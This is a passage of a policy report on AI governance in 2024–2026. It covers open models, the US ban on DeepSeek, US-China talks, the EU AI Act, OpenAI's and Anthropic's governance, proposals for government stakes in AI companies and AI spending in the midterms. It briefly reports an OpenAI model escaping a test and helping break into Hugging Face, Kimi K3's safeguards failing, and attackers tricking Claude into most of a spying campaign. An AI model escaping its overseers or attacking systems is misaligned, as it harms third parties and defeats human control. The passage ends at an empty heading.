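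Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising American open models would let other countries take the lead in them. This is a strong argument against restricting American developers while Chinese ones publish freely, but a weaker one against testing a model before anyone publishes it, which would not need to stop most releases. According to Just Security's summary of the debate, opponents of open models fear harmful retraining and the loss of safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards failed in tests even without retraining, which gives that fear some support.

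The administration has so far found it easier to restrict its own purchases. The Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, including from other companies' software, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order dated from late July and became public on 19 October. The department said it was worried that federal data might reach China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company. It applies much less to a copy of the model on an agency's own servers, although such a copy might have hidden flaws. No public record shows that any agency was using DeepSeek before the order.

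### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's commerce ministry condemned the DeepSeek order as discrimination. In the same statement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), it asked Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". The US government had announced this regular dialogue a month earlier, after a summit in September, along with a channel for each government to tell the other about AI incidents.

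If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message through the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, if Beijing believed it. But the channel does not limit what either country may build.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control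 of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

| Subject | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments, in their written accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | The US government announced it, and China's commerce ministry has since referred to it |
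| Incident channel, September 2026 | The US government announced it |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump, in remarks without details |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, but neither government in writing |

The nuclear commitment is the most specific of these and the easiest to make, because neither government is known to want a machine to launch its missiles. Bessent's version would cover far more, including drones and the choice of targets. Without a text, the meaning of "involved" is unclear, and each side can later deny having made the commitment.

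### What the European Union can require

The European Union has standing legal powers over frontier models that the US government lacks. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer whose model passes 10^25 training operations, or is about to, must tell the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model is still not dangerous enough for the Act's stricter rules.

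Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Above the threshold, Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open models are exempt from some of the basic duties only if they fall below the threshold.

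These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

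Most developers have chosen to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing carries no direct penalty, but a company that refuses must convince the Commission in some other way that it obeys the law.

The Act excludes military and national-security uses. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have a weak claim over an unreleased model like the one that helped break into Hugging Face. An order to withdraw Kimi K3 would not reach the copies that Europeans had already downloaded. Most importantly, the Act gives Europe no power to keep a model available. The Commission's strongest sanction is to bar a model from the European market, which would not restore access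 if Washington cut off a model again.

### What the June cut-off taught other governments

When Anthropic switched off its best models in June, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, without any contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from its allies.

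They think this matters most for defence against hackers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign to spy on about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had tricked Claude into doing 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. A country would be in trouble if its attackers had such tools and its defenders had lost them. But Woodward and Rogoyski call this a danger for the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

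Most countries cannot realistically build a national frontier model. The cost of leading models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend a mixture of measures, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open models in reserve, sharing capacity with neighbouring countries, training specialists and fixing basic security.

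Running a model within a country's borders would help most if the country held its own copy of the weights, like the Pentagon's installed copy of Claude. But export control was designed to regulate sending a closed model's weights abroad, so an ally would need US permission to protect itself in this way against the US cutting off access. The US government as well as the company would need to promise access, and a later administration could break that promise.

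Open models avoid that problem but create others. A government can download Kimi K3 and keep it for good. But the model is well behind the best closed ones at finding serious flaws, the next version might need a Chinese export licence, and the government might face American pressure not to use Chinese technology. Woodward and Rogoyski call this option more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. It still seems the cheapest safeguard available, provided the government tests the model before relying on it.

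European governments have mostly responded by seeking influence over the two leading countries. Britain has a testing institute that can examine both American and Chinese models, an ability that Washington wants. Britain's joint work with CAISI on Kimi K3 came only a month after the cut-off. Britain's plans for its G20 presidency and the Security Council meeting that France convened are also attempts to gain influence. These efforts may give Europeans earlier warning and a better chance of being heard, but they would not restore a model that the US government had switched off.

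Countries with large data centres face a different pressure. The United States and China both want to use their machines, but the United States sets conditions on the use of American chips. After the November chip rule, Malaysia prepared to warn its data centres about companies on American blacklists, and data centres in Asia began to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to headlines in The Business Times.

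Beijing is offering an alternative through its World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which 29 countries joined as founding signatories in July. The Asia Society reports that no major Western democracy joined and that the organisation concentrates on infrastructure and training for developing countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as part of an attempt to set the rules for AI as Chinese models catch up. In the October export draft, the commerce ministry promises members easier access to Chinese technology for shared projects, which gives countries a practical reason to join. However, a government that turns to Beijing because Washington proved unreliable would still depend on a foreign state that can restrict access through export licences.

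### The UN's scientific panel

Countries without frontier laboratories have a vote at the United Nations. A 2024 UN report counted seven major international agreements and initiatives on AI. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined them all, and about a hundred countries had joined none, according to Chesterman, who worked on the report. Chesterman also says that when governments discussed a more ambitious structure that year, there was "no appetite and even less money" for it.

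In August 2025 they created something smaller: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting of governments, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections, and they serve as individuals. They review existing research and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. Military AI is outside their remit.

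The panel can give a small country's ministers an account of the risks that does not come from a company or a rival power, but it cannot demand access to a model, inspect a laboratory or delay a release. It sees unpublished evidence only if developers or their governments choose to share it, and the evidence about the most capable models is often confidential.

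## 2024 to 2026: who owns and governs the AI companies

The UN's panel depends on a few company boards for access to information about the most capable models. Unusually, two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each gave a separate body the power to choose directors, so that investors could not force the company to put profit ahead of safety.

### OpenAI's charity and its 2025 restructuring

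OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Research soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money. The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary. Their duty was to the mission, and investors could not remove them.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and within days the board gave in and reinstated him. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, including Helen Toner. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff, who wanted him back.

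Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who know of only one earlier company with mission guardians of this kind. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the brand's Israeli licence. Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value over the following months, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the brand in Israel.

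Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can hurt investors and still bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Two cases are limited evidence, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its board had done nothing. In both cases, though, the guardians had the formal power to decide but could not keep their decision in force.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors. OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change.

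The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can order precautions, up to halting the release of a model. On paper, this gives the committee a power over releases that neither California's SB 53 nor the executive order of June 2026 gives to any official. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant changes to its governance.

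Jesse Fried doubts that the new directors are much more constrained than those of 2023. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it oversees. If the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. The agreement's strength therefore depends largely on whether the attorneys general would refuse. California's Rob Bonta at least showed that he would confront OpenAI when he sued it in November 2026 over its safety claims.

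### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, tried to undo the conversion in court. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of stealing a charity. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to the charity, according to Ruwitch (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the deadline was three years and that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

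OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They also pointed out that the charity's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The stake's value is a good answer to the charge that somebody robbed the charity, but it doesn't show whether the charity really controls the company. No court has examined that question, because the case was decided on a filing deadline. The two attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to examine it.

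### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

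In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, national-security specialist Richard Fontaine and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, thought the trust was better equipped to deal with foreign policy and economic disruption than with loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

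The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it lacked a majority in October, when one of its four seats was vacant and it had chosen three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

For one designated board seat, the nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

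If the committee sided with the founders in a dispute, the trust could therefore fill only three seats, the same number as the founders, and the employees would decide which side got a fourth. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic has thus written into its charter something like the power OpenAI's employees seized in 2023.

### What the stock-market listing changed

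Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) sets out who can vote under the new charter.

| Holder | Share of the general vote | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1 percent | Three of seven |
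| All holders of ordinary shares | 49.9 percent | None without the founders' agreement |
| Amazon, Google and other partners with non-voting shares | None | None |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven, including the designated seat |

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their special share. If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Before the listing, one group of investors elected its own director, but the founders now control that vote too.

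Investors used to have the more drastic power to abolish the trust and remove its directors by a large enough majority. In June, Jesse Fried thought this made Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, because the trustees would not push investors too far. The trust agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check how such a vote would work.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then have more say, but the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board.

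Anthropic faces financial pressure from its suppliers as well as its shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, and although neither has general votes, both supply its computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, so it has to keep selling its models. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights if Anthropic does not pay its rent, though there is no sign that any supplier has used those rights to influence it.

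Public-benefit status does little to settle how Anthropic should weigh those pressures. It lets directors turn down profit for the mission, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that they have wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who tested GPT-2's fake news in 2019, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The training delay that Amodei announced less than two weeks after the listing was an easy test because the shares rose that day.

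### From a government project to public stakes

While the companies were working out how to limit investors' power, some people in Washington were asking whether they should be private at all. In his June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He could not believe that the government would leave this to a start-up. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

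Aschenbrenner imagined something like a joint venture or a very large defence contract, and the commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Neither proposal required the state to take over a company. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn was more explicit, referring to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as planning for a contingency.

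In June 2026 attention turned to government ownership of shares in AI companies. President Trump expressed interest in the idea, and senior officials held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to reports cited in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies.

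The obvious precedent was Intel, the chipmaker in which the government acquired a stake of just under 10 percent in August 2025. The government paid about $8.9 billion, using federal grants and contract payments that Intel was expecting, and took no board seat. Buying a similar stake in a frontier developer would be much harder. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before Anthropic's listing, a tenth of the company would cost $150 billion, and Anthropic had no comparable amount of unpaid grants to convert.

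Buying ordinary shares would not give a government much control either. If it bought every ordinary share on the market, Anthropic's founders would still have more general votes, and the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors. The rules that limit investors' control of these companies would also limit a government's, unless Congress overrode them or the companies agreed to change their charters.

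### How far soft nationalisation has gone

The Cairo Review expects soft nationalisation to happen in three stages. It expects Washington to consider outright nationalisation only if those stages fail or a crisis strikes.

| Stage | What the government gains | The United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what developers are building, through reports, tests and security rules | Partial: federal testing is voluntary, and the duty to report under Biden's order is gone, but some states require incident reports |
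| Conditional permission | A say over some releases and over who may use the most dangerous abilities | Case by case: officials forced the recall of Fable 5, approved users of Mythos 5 and had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Secret joint work, military reliance on the models, and priority in the use of chips and power | Begun: models run on classified systems, but the government is not publicly known to direct developers' computing power |

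These stages have not happened in order. The military was using Claude on secret networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations, before any federal law required a developer to report what it was training. The government can therefore work closely with a company on one model and still be surprised by the next. The second stage is the least settled, because it rests on disputed export rules and companies' willingness to comply.

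The Cairo Review lists events that could push Washington further, including a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities and military dependence on a private supplier. Both arguably happened in 2026, with Mythos and the Pentagon's reliance on Claude. The government responded by restricting access and finding other suppliers. This suggests that only something considerably worse would lead to a government takeover, at least while several companies can supply similar models.

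### Whether the public should own a share

One argument for public ownership is that nobody elected the people now in charge. Four founders can control a shareholder vote at Anthropic, and at OpenAI the same few people run the charity and supervise the company. Segal writes that technology companies are becoming comparable in power to countries in some respects, and that they could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A government that owned a developer could examine its research without requesting access.

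The other argument for a public stake is that it would give everyone part of the financial gain from AI. If AI does much of the work that people are now paid for, shareholders will collect the profits while workers lose wages. Alaska shares oil revenue in a similar way, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both full nationalisation and smaller government stakes. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas a government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. Officials who regulated the industry would also have a reason to favour the company the government owned. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

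The Pentagon case illustrates the danger of abuse. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the managers and removed the limits on surveillance. Supporters of public stakes can reply that an independent fund could hold the shares without voting them, as Amazon and Google do with theirs. This would greatly reduce the risk, but the government would give up the control that the first argument was meant to secure.

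A takeover might also fail because the staff left. The government could seize the weights and offices, but OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly researchers can threaten to move. According to the Cairo Review, the same worry is one reason Beijing steers its AI companies rather than seizing them. The original Manhattan Project attracted leading scientists, but that was during a world war, and they had no trillion-dollar competitors to join instead. A minority stake would probably cause fewer departures, since it need not change who runs the laboratory.

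The Constitution would make a takeover slow and expensive. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The government must also pay fair compensation for property it takes. Half of OpenAI at its May 2026 valuation of $852 billion and half of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion would together cost nearly $1.2 trillion. Congress could try to collect the shares as a tax instead, but the companies would almost certainly challenge that in court.

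Segal warns that overstepping could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American AI. The June cut-off had already given foreign customers a reason for such distrust.

A tax on AI profits could raise money for the public without giving the government an interest in the companies' share prices. Congress could also require inspections, or let a regulator block a dangerous model, without buying a stake in the companies. Ownership would add the most if the government wanted to direct research, for example by making a laboratory give up profitable work to spend years on safety. That is close to the project Aschenbrenner foresaw, and it would give the president more power than any of the stakes discussed in June.

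## August 2025 to November 2026: frontier AI in American elections

A tax on AI profits, compulsory inspections and a power to block models would each need a majority in Congress. From August 2025, rival groups of AI executives, employees and investors spent tens of millions of dollars to influence congressional elections.

### Where the money came from

Most of the money went through super PACs. These groups can legally raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. They may not give money to candidates' campaigns or coordinate their spending with them.

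The first large super PAC for AI was Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings list $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

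Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, which it calls a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS describes that phrase as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The group supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. A super PAC using this method raises a very large fund, punishes candidates who want rules its donors oppose, and helps friendly candidates in both parties. The fund can work without being spent, because a legislator who expects a multimillion-dollar campaign against them may drop a bill.

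Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. It too has an arm for each party. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in early 2026. Anthropic had given $40 million by November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026). Sledge writes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The company's gift could still help the super PACs indirectly by paying for other work that the network would otherwise have had to fund itself.

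Two more groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wanted to make accepting the industry's money a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions. Tomorrow Together's leaders included Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

By 6 November 2026, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million for or against federal candidates. Gage takes this total from a tracker of FEC filings run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Groups favouring light regulation had spent $27.9 million of it, and groups favouring stricter rules had spent $44.4 million. A second tracker, run by the writer Molly White, includes a different set of groups and gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. News reports often gave a figure of $250 million, but $170.5 million of that was cryptocurrency money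 (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*).

The side that wanted more regulation therefore outspent its opponents by about 60 percent. It is unusual for an industry to be outspent this way, and it happened largely because the industry was divided. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It spent only a fraction of that on candidates.

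### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, which Sataua calls the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

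By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it ($21.3 million) on Bores, a candidate for one of 435 House seats.

Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a defence contractor, because the company did work for the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left over that work. An attack on those grounds was more likely to anger Manhattan Democrats than one about AI developers' safety reports. Public First's side had a larger aim than winning one seat. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

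On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the new congressman held similar views.

The race is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, since both leading candidates supported it and the attacks were about something else. Money alone did not decide the result. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The lesson for state legislators who might sponsor an AI bill is mixed. Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, faced an $8 million campaign and lost, but others in the industry spent even more to defend him.

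### The two sides' records

Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Public First began less well. After the first primaries in March, three of its candidates in Texas faced runoffs and a fourth, in North Carolina, led by just over 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

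The table lists the main races that either side entered. The sums come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Groups favouring light regulation | Groups favouring stricter rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
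| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |

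In November, party predicted the winner much better than AI money did. A Democrat won every general-election race in the table except Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. One of those Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047 and won the San Francisco seat Nancy Pelosi had held.

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, meaning those in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Whether that is true depends on which races count as competitive. Moskowitz, whom the network supported, won by about five points, a margin similar to the one in South Carolina, where Andrews beat Graham by a little over four.

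The network's other wins came in safe seats, and such wins make win rates a poor measure of influence. A group that backs ten candidates, each with a 90 percent chance of winning, should expect nine wins even if its money changes nothing. White found that backing likely winners was common in 2024. The advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates that year, of whom 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning and 32 were already in office. Small donations to likely winners may still buy goodwill, but they aren't evidence that a group can elect anyone.

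All 11 targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. All but one of the others were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the party. Gage warns that the groups' effect is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Husted lost even though the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on his side, which suggests that a few hundred thousand dollars mattered little in either direction.

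A fairer test would compare the candidates that AI groups helped or attacked with similar candidates they left alone. The tallies published in November do not make that comparison, so they support a narrower conclusion, that Leading the Future did not become as frightening as its founders had hoped.

Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested, and a spokesman said Conway regretted having given at all. In a sharp departure from its original purpose, the network also spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

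### What the polls measured

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the first three results below before the election, and Gage reports the fourth.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published 23 October | Voters nationally | The most important issue in deciding their vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5 percent chose AI or data centres, and 22 percent the economy |
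| New York Times/Siena, published 4 October | Voters in battleground states | The same | Under 1 percent chose AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Voters nationally | "The most important problem facing the US today" | 3 percent chose AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | People who had voted | How large a factor AI and data centres were in their vote | 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor |

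The results are compatible because the polls used different questions. In the first three, people had to choose one issue above all others. In the exit poll, voters rated how much a named subject mattered, and they could call any number of subjects a major factor. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living could name the economy in the first three polls and still call data centres a major factor in the exit poll because of an electricity bill. The exit poll probably exaggerates the importance of AI, and the others understate it.

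None of these questions covered what the government should do about frontier models. Hashim and Irwin write that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation", and politicians of both parties evidently thought so too. But "regulation" might mean a limit on chatbots for children, a higher electricity tariff for data centres or a power to block the release of a model, and a voter can want one of these without having a view on the others.

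### Divisions within the parties

Republicans are split between allies of the technology industry and populists who distrust it. President Trump tried in 2025 and 2026 to stop states from regulating AI, yet Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign. A super PAC that Trump supported attacked Democrats for their ties to data centres. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how the backlash put Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side as Sanders, a socialist senator.

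Democrats mostly agree that AI needs more rules but disagree on how far to go. At one end is Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement. He had also joined Sanders in pushing for public ownership, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. Others have focused on household costs. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 partly by promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity, GZERO Media noted in a discussion of whether other Democrats would copy her.

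They also disagree about tactics. Public First gave money to Republicans because it wants both parties to support safety rules. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together would rather make Democrats the party that opposes the AI industry. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the new majority will divide, because many different kinds of Democrat won and voters will now judge the party on results.

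### The November result and the data-centre measures

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. With a few seats still undecided, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients.

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The industry lost 40 of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Some measures imposed temporary halts and others permanent bans, and a few were aimed at particular projects. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large companies that want tax breaks (Merchant 2026, *A generative election*, quoting Semafor).

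These votes were about data centre construction. Opponents usually complain about electricity bills, water and land use, and they would have the same complaints if the data centres weren't used for AI. A town council can refuse a building permit, but it has no say over which models a company releases, what the Pentagon may do with them or who holds the weights.

The votes could still affect whether a company trains a model, because training requires data centres. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. A shortage on that scale might slow frontier development more than the companies' promises have. But it would slow both careful and careless developers, as well as hospitals and banks that only want to run existing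 models. Developers could also build elsewhere, including abroad, so the effect on the pace of AI is uncertain even if every measure survives.

### Whether AI moved votes

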